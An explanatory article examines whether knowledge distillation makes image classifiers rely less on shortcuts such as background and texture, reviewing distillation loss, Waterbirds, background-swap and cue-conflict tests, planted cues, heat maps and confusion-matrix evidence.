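# Whether knowledge distillation reduces shortcut reliance in image classifiers

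## Knowledge distillation, shortcuts and the claim being tested

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. It is usually used because a very large network, or an ensemble of several networks, can be too slow and expensive to serve to many users, while a small network trained in the ordinary way tends to make more mistakes. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and standard form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators.

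Distillation might also make image classifiers less reliant on shortcuts. Classifiers often reach the right answer by using the wrong part of the picture, for instance by detecting the water behind a duck and largely ignoring the duck. If a large teacher depends less on the water, a student that reproduces its outputs might depend less on it too. This is an open question for convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small filters applied across the whole image.

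### Logits, softmax and soft labels

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns one number for each class. These numbers are the logits, and they can have any size or sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the logit of class k, the sum in the denominator runs over all classes, and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher with three classes receives a photograph of a duck and outputs logits of 8, 4 and 0.

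| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 8 | 0.982 | 0.665 |
| Gull | 4 | 0.018 | 0.245 |
| Sparrow | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.090 |

The hard label for this photograph is "duck", or (1, 0, 0) as a vector. The teacher's probabilities are the soft label. At temperature 1 the soft label is nearly the same as the hard one, and the difference between gull and sparrow is too small to have much effect on training. Raising the temperature to 4 keeps the order of the classes but moves enough probability onto the wrong answers for their order to matter. Hinton and colleagues saw this extra information as the point of the method. A picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot, and a hard label omits this difference. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan,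 2019) adds that high probabilities on several classes may mean that the image lies close to the boundary between them.

### The distillation loss

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. In plain distillation the loss has two parts:

L = (1 − α) · H(y, p^S(1)) + α · T² · KL(p^T(T) ‖ p^S(T))

- y is the hard label, and p^S(1) is the student's probability vector at temperature 1.
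- H is the cross-entropy, which for a hard label comes to minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives the correct class.
- p^T(T) and p^S(T) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, both at temperature T.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k p^T_k log(p^T_k / p^S_k), which is zero when the two vectors match and grows as they part.
- α, the distillation weight, lies between 0 and 1 and sets the share of the loss that goes to soft labels.

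The factor T² keeps the relative weight of the two parts of the loss roughly constant when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues show that it is needed because the gradients from the soft labels shrink roughly as 1/T². They write the soft part as a cross-entropy instead of a divergence, but this doesn't change the student's training because the two differ only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone.

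The second part of the loss penalises a student for ranking the wrong classes differently from the teacher. If a student's logits for the duck photograph are 8 for duck, 0 for gull and 4 for sparrow, it reverses the teacher's order for gull and sparrow, yet its hard-label loss is 0.018, the same as the teacher's. The divergence at temperature 4 is 0.155, or about 2.5 after multiplication by 16, so training will push the student towards the teacher's ordering. The weight given to each part varies a good deal in practice. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the hard labels, whereas Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, used soft-label weights from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the pair of networks.

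### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. It is often more convenient to use the word for the cue that such a rule uses, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) does when it defines a shortcut as a feature that predicts the label in training but stops predicting it when conditions change.

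The standard example comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on all 56 waterbirds on land.

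An ordinary test set does not expose such a rule, because it has the same correlations as the training set. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. Shape, location and a count of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all separate the two classes equally well. A small fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer correlated with class. The training data cannot determine which rule is intended, so that is a human judgement. Alavi points out that when the intended cue is imperfect, the shortcut carries extra information about the label, so a classifier that drops it loses some accuracy on data where the original correlations hold.

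### Background, texture and shape

People often speak of a classifier that "looks at the object" as though this were a single property. At least three cues are involved.

Background is everything in the picture except the object, including other things that usually appear with it. Geirhos and colleagues report that networks misclassify a cow on a beach, and may label an empty green hillside a "herd of grazing sheep". Texture is the look of a surface, such as fur or elephant skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning roughly that the pattern is much the same throughout. The paper defines object shape as the contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline.

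Their best-known image combines the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classifies it as an Indian elephant. Across a whole set of such images, ResNet-50 chose the shape in 22% of the cases where its answer matched either the shape or the texture, while human observers did so in 96%. This percentage is called the shape bias. The set was made from objects on white backgrounds, so the images contained no scene that a network could use. A student could therefore gain a good deal of shape bias and still classify any bird over water as a waterbird.

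It could even do worse. Alavi analyses a simple linear classifier that gives each cue a weight of log(r / (1 − r)), where r is how often the cue agrees with the label in training. With invented agreement rates of 90% for shape, 95% for background and 80% for texture, the weights are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. For a waterbird on land with plumage typical of its class, shape and texture together contribute 3.58 towards "waterbird" and the background contributes 2.94 towards "landbird", so the classifier is right. If the same classifier is trained so that texture no longer counts, only shape's 2.20 supports "waterbird", and the classifier labels the bird a landbird. The background's weight is the same, but texture no longer helps to outweigh it.

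*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) had already raised the practical form of this problem, in which mitigating one shortcut amplifies reliance on others. Alavi's explanation rests on a stylised model in a single preprint, though the deep networks trained for the same work did change in the predicted direction. Claims that distillation reduces reliance on background and on texture therefore need separate evidence.

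### The comparison that tests the claim

The claim is that a distilled student depends less on the shortcut than a hard-label student of the same architecture, trained on the same data with the same training budget. The hard-label student is the case α = 0 in the loss above, so a clean experiment changes only α.

The effect of training length is easy to overlook. Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way, without a teacher, scored 6.7% on its worst group after one pass through Waterbirds and 60.0% after 300 passes. A distilled student could show a similar improvement just because it trained for longer, and the improvement would be wrongly attributed to the teacher.

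Many comparisons are between the student and its teacher, which cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of network size. The best illustration, *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), uses classifiers of network traffic rather than images. It describes an experiment with a planted feature that agreed with the correct class in a set share of the training data. Reliance was measured by flipping the feature to a wrong value at test time and recording the fall in macro-F1 (an average over classes that runs from 0 to 1). With 90% agreement in training, the teacher lost 0.103 and the two students, one distilled and one trained on hard labels, lost between 0.185 and 0.196. Both students relied on the feature about twice as much as the teacher, so comparing only the teacher and the distilled student would wrongly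 suggest that distillation nearly doubles shortcut reliance. Across the settings with 90% and 100% agreement, the distilled student relied on the feature slightly less than the hard-label student, by 0.032, but the difference came from the 100% case, where the hard-label student's score collapsed almost completely.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A student that depends on the background less than a very bad teacher does may still depend on it more than if it had been trained without a teacher.

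Average accuracy alone is no better a guide to shortcut reliance. Sagawa and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s on Waterbirds, one in the ordinary way and one with a loss aimed at the worst group. Their average accuracies were 97.3% and 97.4%, but their worst-group accuracies were 60.0% and 76.9%. Worst-group accuracy can also mislead, because distillation tends to make students better overall. If a student's average accuracy rises from 95% to 97% and its worst-group accuracy from 60% to 62%, the gap is still 35 percentage points. Tests that change the background or set shape against texture measure shortcut reliance more directly. However, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a good result mainly confirms that a model avoids the particular shortcut tested and leaves open whether it now uses meaningful features, so less reliance on background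 is not in itself evidence of more reliance on shape.

### Why the claim is plausible, and why it is doubtful

The argument for distillation is that a larger model may have learned better features and that its outputs contain some information about them. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on handwritten digits, shifting the images by up to two pixels, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, trained on unshifted images, made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also matched the teacher's soft labels. They concluded that the soft labels had passed on some of what the teacher learned from the shifted images. They may be right, but the small network trained alone had no regularisation (no measure against overfitting), and the soft labels may instead have helped by providing it.

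Ojha and colleagues addressed that objection. They trained a ResNet-50 teacher on photographs with randomly altered colours, then distilled it into a smaller ResNet-18 that never saw the alterations. They measured how often each network gave the same answer for a photograph and its recoloured copy. The teacher scored 92.5%, a student without a teacher 71.3% and the distilled student 82.1%, which closed about half the gap. When they repeated the distillation with a teacher that had not trained on altered colours, the students' scores dropped considerably, so most of the gain came from this particular teacher and little from soft labels as such. Insensitivity to colour is very different from insensitivity to background, but the experiment does show, against the right baseline, that a student can acquire its teacher's response to a cue from the teacher's outputs alone.

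The same mechanism is the main reason to doubt that distillation reduces shortcut reliance. In another experiment, Ojha and colleagues used a teacher that classified the gender of faces less accurately for one race than for others. A student trained without the teacher on a suitably chosen set of faces was roughly fair. After distillation on the same faces, the student was more accurate overall but gained less on the race where the teacher was weak. A teacher trained in the usual way on data that contain a shortcut may likewise pass on the shortcut. In the duck example, gull came second with a probability of 0.245, perhaps because ducks and gulls have similar bodies or because both tend to appear over water. The soft label is the same in either case. In medical imaging, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports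 that the shortcuts easiest to pick up did the most harm when they were present in the teacher's training data.

A debiased teacher, one trained or adjusted so that it does not depend on a known shortcut, removes this worry but leaves two others. The first is the data used for distillation. If nearly every waterbird in it is over water, a student may be able to match even a perfect teacher fairly well by using the water. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) found that simple distillation methods fell to nearly random accuracy on test images when the training data contained artificial correlations of this sort, while a more elaborate method held up. The second is the student's size. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026), which proposes a method for steering students away from shortcuts, acknowledges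 that severely compressed students may still need low-level cues to tell the classes apart. The results for the traffic classifiers are consistent with this. The teacher relied on the planted feature about half as much as a small network did, and with 90% agreement in training almost none of that advantage reached the student.

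## Tests that separate object from background and shape from texture

Testing whether a distilled student relies less on a shortcut than a hard-label student requires images in which the shortcut and the object indicate different classes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that ordinary test sets often repeat the correlations in the training data, so they contain few such images. Researchers therefore create them by moving objects onto other backgrounds, giving an object the texture of something else, or adding an artificial cue whose correlation with the class they control.

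### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. Class and background together define four groups. The original paper gives the sizes of the full training set and its smallest group, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts for all four groups.

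| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so the rare combinations have enough images to estimate accuracy reasonably well. To compute average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each of the four groups by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land get so little weight that a classifier could misclassify all of them and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

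A student with higher worst-group accuracy classifies birds on misleading backgrounds more accurately, but it doesn't necessarily rely on the background less. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, and a student that favors "landbird" when its prediction is uncertain will do badly on waterbirds on land for that reason alone. Comparing its accuracy on waterbirds on land and on water helps separate this bias from background reliance, since the bias affects both groups.

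Settings other than training length can also change the score a lot. Sagawa and colleagues greatly increased the penalty on large weights, a standard guard against overfitting, and lowered the learning rate to suit. The worst-group accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 dropped from 60.0% to 21.3%, while its average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%. An experimenter who tunes the distilled student but not the hard-label one could easily create such a difference by accident. Two equally good students can also differ by two or three percentage points by chance, because the standard error is about 1.9 points with 642 test images and an accuracy near 60%.

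Some of the labels are also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) identifies three landbird species that are labeled "waterbird". A student that recognizes one of these birds as a landbird by its body is marked wrong, and if the background is land, the error counts against waterbirds on land, the group that usually has the lowest accuracy. Two of the methods the paper tested unexpectedly had higher worst-group accuracy on a deliberately shifted version of Waterbirds than on the original, which the paper attributes to these labels.

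### The Backgrounds Challenge

Waterbirds has only two classes, and each bird has only one background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a broader test from ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which many image classifiers train. They grouped part of it into nine classes, such as dog, vehicle, insect and fish, with 450 test images each. An algorithm separated each object from its surroundings, and the researchers removed the bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. Three of the resulting image sets matter most here:

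- Mixed-Same puts the object on a background from another image of the same class.
- Mixed-Rand puts it on a background from a randomly chosen class.
- Only-FG (foreground only) puts it on plain black.

The measure of background reliance is the difference between the first two:

BG-Gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Xiao and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other on only the nine classes. Their results show why the subtraction starts from accuracy on Mixed-Same rather than on the untouched photographs.

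| Training data | Original photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

The second network depends on the background more than twice as much as the first, as measured by the drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand. Both sets are made by cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, so subtracting one accuracy from the other removes most of the effect of these flaws. The drop from the original photographs to Mixed-Rand includes that effect, and it is about the same for both networks, at 19.9 and 20.7 points. The first network loses 13.9 points on Mixed-Same, where the background still suits the object, so most of its drop comes from the cutting and pasting.

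The gap between accuracy on Mixed-Same and accuracy on Mixed-Rand can shrink because Mixed-Rand accuracy rises or because Mixed-Same accuracy falls. In the second case the student has lost a useful cue without gaining anything, and a student that guessed at random would have a gap of zero. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if accuracy on Mixed-Rand does not fall. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand images, and its accuracy on them was 17.3 points higher than that of a network trained on the original photographs, though it did worse on the original photographs. They also made a harder set, Mixed-Next, in which the background always comes from one particular wrong class, whereas about one in nine Mixed-Rand backgrounds matches the object by chance.

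*Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes the comparison stricter by pairing the images, so that the same object appears in the same place and at the same size in both sets. Pairing also lets researchers count changed answers as well as the net loss in accuracy. If 15 answers in 100 go from right to wrong and 5 go from wrong to right, the accuracy gap is 10 points, but the background changed at least 20 answers.

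*Inference Dynamics* treats Only-FG as a stricter way of removing the background. But few training photographs show an object on plain black, so a low score may be due mostly to the unusual image rather than the missing background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places its cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise. If a student fails on all three, that is more convincing evidence that it relies on the background than failure on black alone. Removing the object instead of the background has a different problem, because the hole reveals the object's size. Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained on Only-FG classified about 23% of background-only images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

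### Cue-conflict images

An object keeps both its shape and its texture when it is placed on a new background, so neither Waterbirds nor the Backgrounds Challenge can separate the two. To separate them, Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 everyday classes. They kept only pictures that four standard networks all classified correctly. They then used an algorithm called style transfer to produce 1,280 images, each combining the layout of an object photograph with the surface patterns of a texture photograph. The filtering step is worth repeating for a small student, which may fail on a cat with elephant skin simply because it can't recognise the cat in the original photograph.

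The network classifies each image, and the experimenter translates its answer from ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the 16. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Answers that match neither drop out. Suppose two students classify 1,000 images whose shape and texture conflict, with these invented results:

| Student | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
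|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-label | 240 | 560 | 200 | 240 / 800 = 30% |
| Distilled | 200 | 300 | 500 | 200 / 500 = 40% |

The distilled student has the higher shape bias even though it recognised fewer shapes, because its recognition of textures fell more. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection with a more extreme example, in which a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Experimenters can easily fix this by also reporting the shape and texture counts, which they already have from calculating the bias.

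Kim and colleagues also show that measured shape bias depends heavily on which labels are allowed as answers. Averaged over many convolutional networks, the top answer among all labels matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When they limited the candidate labels, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. For the same networks, the formula gives a shape bias of 16% from the first pair of averages and 40% from the second. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both handled the labels the same way.

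### How much of the texture bias comes from the background

Style transfer covers the whole picture, so the elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that this gives the texture class an unfair advantage in networks that add up local evidence from every part of an image. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already tested this directly by making the background white and gradually restoring its texture. A ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background texture returned.

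Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, reached a similar result with a test from child psychology. From about the age of two, children tend to extend a new word to objects of the same shape. Psychologists test this by naming one object and asking whether the object with the same shape or the one with the same texture shares its name. Tartaglini and colleagues gave a network three such images and recorded its responses in the layer before the output. They counted a choice for shape whenever the response to the first image was more similar to the response to the shape match than to the response to the texture match. This procedure counts every trial.

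On the original cue-conflict images, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose shape in only 2% of trials. That share rose as the researchers faded the background to white, and every network they tested preferred shape when texture remained only inside the outline. The white background seems to have mattered more than the procedure modeled on tests of children, because the networks trained with labels showed a very similar pattern under the standard classification method.

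This is a serious objection to the original test, but it doesn't show that convolutional networks see objects as children do. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had only a slight preference for shape. A ResNet-50 with random weights had a rather strong one, perhaps because the two objects with the same shape overlapped almost exactly. When Tartaglini and colleagues placed the objects at random positions, all the networks still chose shape more often than chance. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, the preference was weaker overall, though stronger in trained networks than in untrained ones. The procedure also bypasses the output layer. It measures which images the network represents as similar, so the final choice of class could still depend on something else.

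A distilled student's shape bias could rise because the student relies less on the background, which contains some of the competing texture, even if it uses the object's shape exactly as before. Repeating the test with white backgrounds would help separate this effect from a greater use of shape.

Burgert and colleagues prefer to remove one cue at a time and measure the remaining accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed the texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall outline, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts. They conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel. But by the paper's own measurements, such a filter leaves roughly half of the texture signal, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves less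 than a fifth of the shape signal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ResNet-50 needs local shape, but weaker evidence that it can do without texture.

Kim and colleagues propose replacing the cue-conflict images with REFINED-BIAS, which scores shape and texture separately. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten recognised mainly by texture, such as brain coral, with 300 source images each. Each score is the mean reciprocal rank of the correct class among all of the network's labels. If the correct class comes first, second and fourth on three images, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. People agreed far more on the texture of these images than on the texture of the original cue-conflict images, with agreement scores of 0.80 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because the shape and texture scores come from different classes,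 they are more useful for comparing two students on one cue than for deciding which cue a single student prefers.

### Planted cues

Natural cues are hard to separate cleanly, so some experimenters plant one of their own, as in the network-traffic experiment. In images the cue is a mark such as a coloured patch, and the measure is

reliance = accuracy with the correct mark − accuracy with a wrong mark

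The main advantage of this design is that the rest of the image stays identical in the two conditions and the experimenter knows exactly how reliable the cue was in training. The main drawback is that a patch in a corner is much simpler than a background such as a lake, so a student model may respond to the two quite differently.

Flipping a cue is a harder test than deleting it. For example, a student might score 95% with the correct mark, 88% with no mark and 60% with a wrong one. Deleting the mark lowers accuracy by 7 points, because the student can still use the object, whereas flipping it lowers accuracy by 35, because the mark and the object point to different classes. Deletion can also exaggerate the effect of losing the cue, since a network may learn to treat a missing mark as a cue in itself. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network that had learned to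 associate a red patch with sheep often classified sheep without the patch as cows.

Accuracy may not reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut. If a misleading mark lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.60, the prediction is still correct, so a reliance score based on accuracy is zero. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports shortcuts that networks used with very little effect on their accuracy. Recording the change in probability as well can reveal such reliance.

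### Why familiar backgrounds make a fairer test

If a student is tested on unfamiliar backgrounds, such as ducks in a desert, a fall in accuracy has two possible causes. The student may have relied on water to recognise ducks, or the desert's colours and patterns may have disturbed its processing of the duck. Geirhos and colleagues met the same difficulty before they made their cue-conflict images, when they tested networks on silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people. Either weak reliance on shape or the unfamiliar format could explain the result, because the networks had been trained on photographs.

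Shuffling familiar backgrounds avoids most of this. The experimenter takes backgrounds of the kinds used in training and reassigns them among the test objects at random, so only the pairing is new to the student. Suppose accuracy is 90% on matched backgrounds, 80% on shuffled ones and 70% on new ones. The first ten-point drop measures reliance on the pairing, and the second reflects the novelty of the backgrounds. Someone who compared only matched and new backgrounds would attribute all twenty points to reliance. The matched images need the same cutting and pasting as the shuffled ones, as in Mixed-Same. New backgrounds are still the right choice for testing whether a classifier will work in a new place.

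### Heat maps

Heat maps colour an image according to how much each region influences the network's output. A simple saliency map does this for single pixels. Grad-CAM, a common method for convolutional networks, works from the gradients at the last convolutional layer, as *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (2024) describes. That layer produces a stack of coarse grids, called channels. For a class with logit z, the calculation is

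w_k = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂z / ∂A^k_ij

map_ij = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A^k_ij)

Here A^k_ij is the value of channel k at position (i, j), and w_k measures how strongly the logit responds to that channel. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero and the result scaled to cover the photograph.

When a heat map is bright over a duck, the network may be using the duck's shape, its texture or the water around it. The duck's outline and feathers occupy the same pixels, so the map can't distinguish shape from texture. It can't rule out the background either, because each position in the last layer draws on a wide area of the image and may carry information about the water. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) describes two networks whose heat maps concentrated strongly on the object. Both performed at about chance level when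 shown the object alone, with the classes balanced, and swapping the background changed roughly three quarters of their predictions.

Tests with planted marks give mixed evidence on how well the maps find a known shortcut. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to label images with a white square in the corner as "automobile". When the square was present, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map always fell on it. On clean images, the brightest point still fell on the empty corner 92% of the time, against 56% for a saliency map. The book counts this in favour of Grad-CAM because it exposed the shortcut even without the square. However, in the example with the red patch and the sheep, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* shows a misclassified image on which Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, although the missing patch explained the error. This is only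 one image, but the map would have misled someone who did not already know about the patch.

Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, observe that most people inspect heat maps one image at a time and assume that the shortcut is visible to a person. Summaries over a whole dataset make it less tempting to cherry-pick examples. Even then, a heat map is best used to find a suspicious region, which the experimenter can then alter to see whether the classifier's prediction changes.

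### Choosing a test

The tests below compare a distilled student with a student trained on hard labels. All except heat maps use images that change or isolate a cue. Heat maps only show which parts of an image the prediction is sensitive to. Confusion matrices and accuracy on blurred or noisy images are less direct evidence of shortcut reliance because they do not separate the object from its background or shape from texture.

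| Question | Test | What to compare | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the student fail when the background misleads it? | Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, and waterbirds on land against waterbirds on water | Different training settings; wrong labels |
| How much does it depend on a suitable background? | Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap together with both accuracies | The gap also shrinks when a student gets worse |
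| Can it recognise the object without a scene? | Only-FG, ideally with several plain backgrounds | Accuracy on each background | Unfamiliar pictures |
| Does it follow shape or texture when they conflict? | Cue-conflict images | Shape bias with n_s and n_t | Texture in the background; discarded answers |
| How well does it use each cue separately? | REFINED-BIAS | Separate shape and texture scores | Different classes for the two cues |
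| Does it need texture or local shape? | Removing one cue at a time | Share of accuracy that survives | Unequal strength of removal |
| Does it use one known cue? | Planted cue, flipped at test time | Fall in accuracy and in probability | The cue may be unlike natural shortcuts |
| Where in the image is its output sensitive? | Grad-CAM or saliency maps | Maps summarised over many images | Mistaking location for the cue that decided the answer |

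## What confusion matrices and corruption scores can show

Confusion matrices and corruption scores are easier to get than background-swap results, which require cut-out objects and some care. A distilled student may confuse fewer classes that share a setting, such as birds and airplanes, which both tend to appear against the sky. It may also do better on noisy or blurred images, perhaps because it depends less on fine texture. Both improvements might well come from relying more on the object's shape, but they might also come from a general gain in accuracy.

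### Fewer birds called airplanes

A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier assigns test images of each true class to each predicted class. Rows are true classes, columns are predicted classes, and correct predictions lie on the diagonal. The table shows the bird row for two hypothetical student models that classify the same 1,000 photographs.

| Student | Bird | Airplane | Any other class | All errors | Airplane share of errors |
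|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-label | 800 | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |
| Distilled | 875 | 25 | 100 | 125 | 20% |

The distilled student calls 25 birds airplanes, down from 40, and its total errors on birds fall from 200 to 125. Both are drops of 37.5%, as we would expect if distillation had made the student better at recognising birds in general, with no particular effect on airplanes. The drop in airplane errors therefore does not by itself show that the student relies less on the sky.

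The airplane row of the confusion matrix matters too, because it shows how many real airplanes the student misses. A student that predicts "airplane" less often will mislabel fewer birds as airplanes but miss more real ones, even if its use of the sky hasn't changed.

Even a fall in the airplane share would leave the cause open, because a confusion matrix does not record backgrounds. Suppose that 500 of the birds have sky behind them and 500 do not. The hard-label student's 40 airplane errors are 30 with sky and 10 without. The distilled student's 25 could divide in either of these ways:

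| Student | Errors with sky | Errors without sky | Total | Difference in error rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-label | 30 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 40 | 4.0 points | 3.0 |
| Distilled, case A | 15 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 25 | 1.0 point | 1.5 |
| Distilled, case B | 19 of 500 | 6 of 500 | 25 | 2.6 points | 3.2 |

In case A, the whole improvement comes from birds against the sky. In case B, errors fall by similar proportions on both kinds of background, and a bird against the sky is still about three times as likely to be called an airplane as one against the other background. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases. The difference in error rates between backgrounds shrinks somewhat even in case B, only because there are fewer errors, so it is safer to report the ratio of the error rates as well.

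Labelling the backgrounds would be of limited help. With 500 images and an error rate of 3% or 4%, the error count varies by about four by chance, so 15 errors are hard to distinguish from 19. A more basic problem is that birds against the sky are often flying, and a bird with its wings spread has roughly the outline of an airplane. A student in case A may have learned to distinguish bird wings from airplane wings and still use the sky as much as before.

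The only way to tell whether a student mistakes flying birds for airplanes because of their outline or because of the sky is to change the background behind the same birds. Suppose the hard-label student calls 30 of the 500 flying birds airplanes on a new patch of sky. If it still calls 28 of them airplanes on a forest background, the outline is probably the cause, but if that number falls to 11, the cause is probably the sky.

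Accuracy on ordinary test images can miss differences between students. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) compares students from two distillation methods, CFGDistill and CaDistill, on a version of the Backgrounds Challenge. Both methods use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, so neither is plain distillation. The two students had matching accuracy on the original photographs and on images with backgrounds from the object's own class, but the CFGDistill student did worse when the background came from another class or was removed.

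### A thesis that infers less use of the background

In a master's thesis, *On effects of Knowledge Distillation on Transfer Learning*, Thapa (2022) infers from a distilled student's confusion matrix that the student uses the background less. The inference does not appear to have been made in any peer-reviewed study. Thapa used CIFAR-10, which consists of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 test images per class. The student was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and the teacher was a vision transformer, a large network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The distillation weight was 0.1, so most of the loss still came from the hard labels.

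Over three runs, average accuracy rose from 93.46% with hard labels to 97.02% with distillation. Thapa also compared two confusion matrices, each from a single run, and found that the remaining mistakes were more often between related classes. For instance, the distilled student confused ships with automobiles and airplanes rather than with birds. Thapa's thesis includes a "guess" that the student learns to "avoid focusing on less relevant features like background".

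The thesis gives the number of correct answers for each class, from which the errors follow.

| True class | Errors, hard-label | Errors, distilled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 84 | 29 | −65% |
| Airplane | 67 | 28 | −58% |
| Dog | 143 | 75 | −48% |
| Cat | 142 | 88 | −38% |
| Bird | 60 | 54 | −10% |
| Ship | 23 | 25 | +9% |
| All ten classes | 723 | 410 | −43% |

These counts give little support to the guess about backgrounds. If the remark about ships refers to photographs of ships, it is based on 23 errors in one run and 25 in the other. Airplanes are also an odd entry in the list of improvements, since ships and airplanes both often appear against a lot of blue. Thapa attributes the confusion of cats with dogs to similar surroundings such as houses, but errors on those two classes fell by 38% and 48%, close to the average for all ten classes. Errors on birds hardly fell. The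 counts don't disprove the guess either, because each total combines several kinds of mistake.

Large differences between classes are not unusual after distillation. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi, 2025), another master's thesis, also reports that distillation affects some classes more than others. A ten-class confusion matrix has 90 off-diagonal cells, and some of them will improve a lot for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, so a researcher who searches the matrix for evidence of reduced shortcut reliance can mistake these improvements for it.

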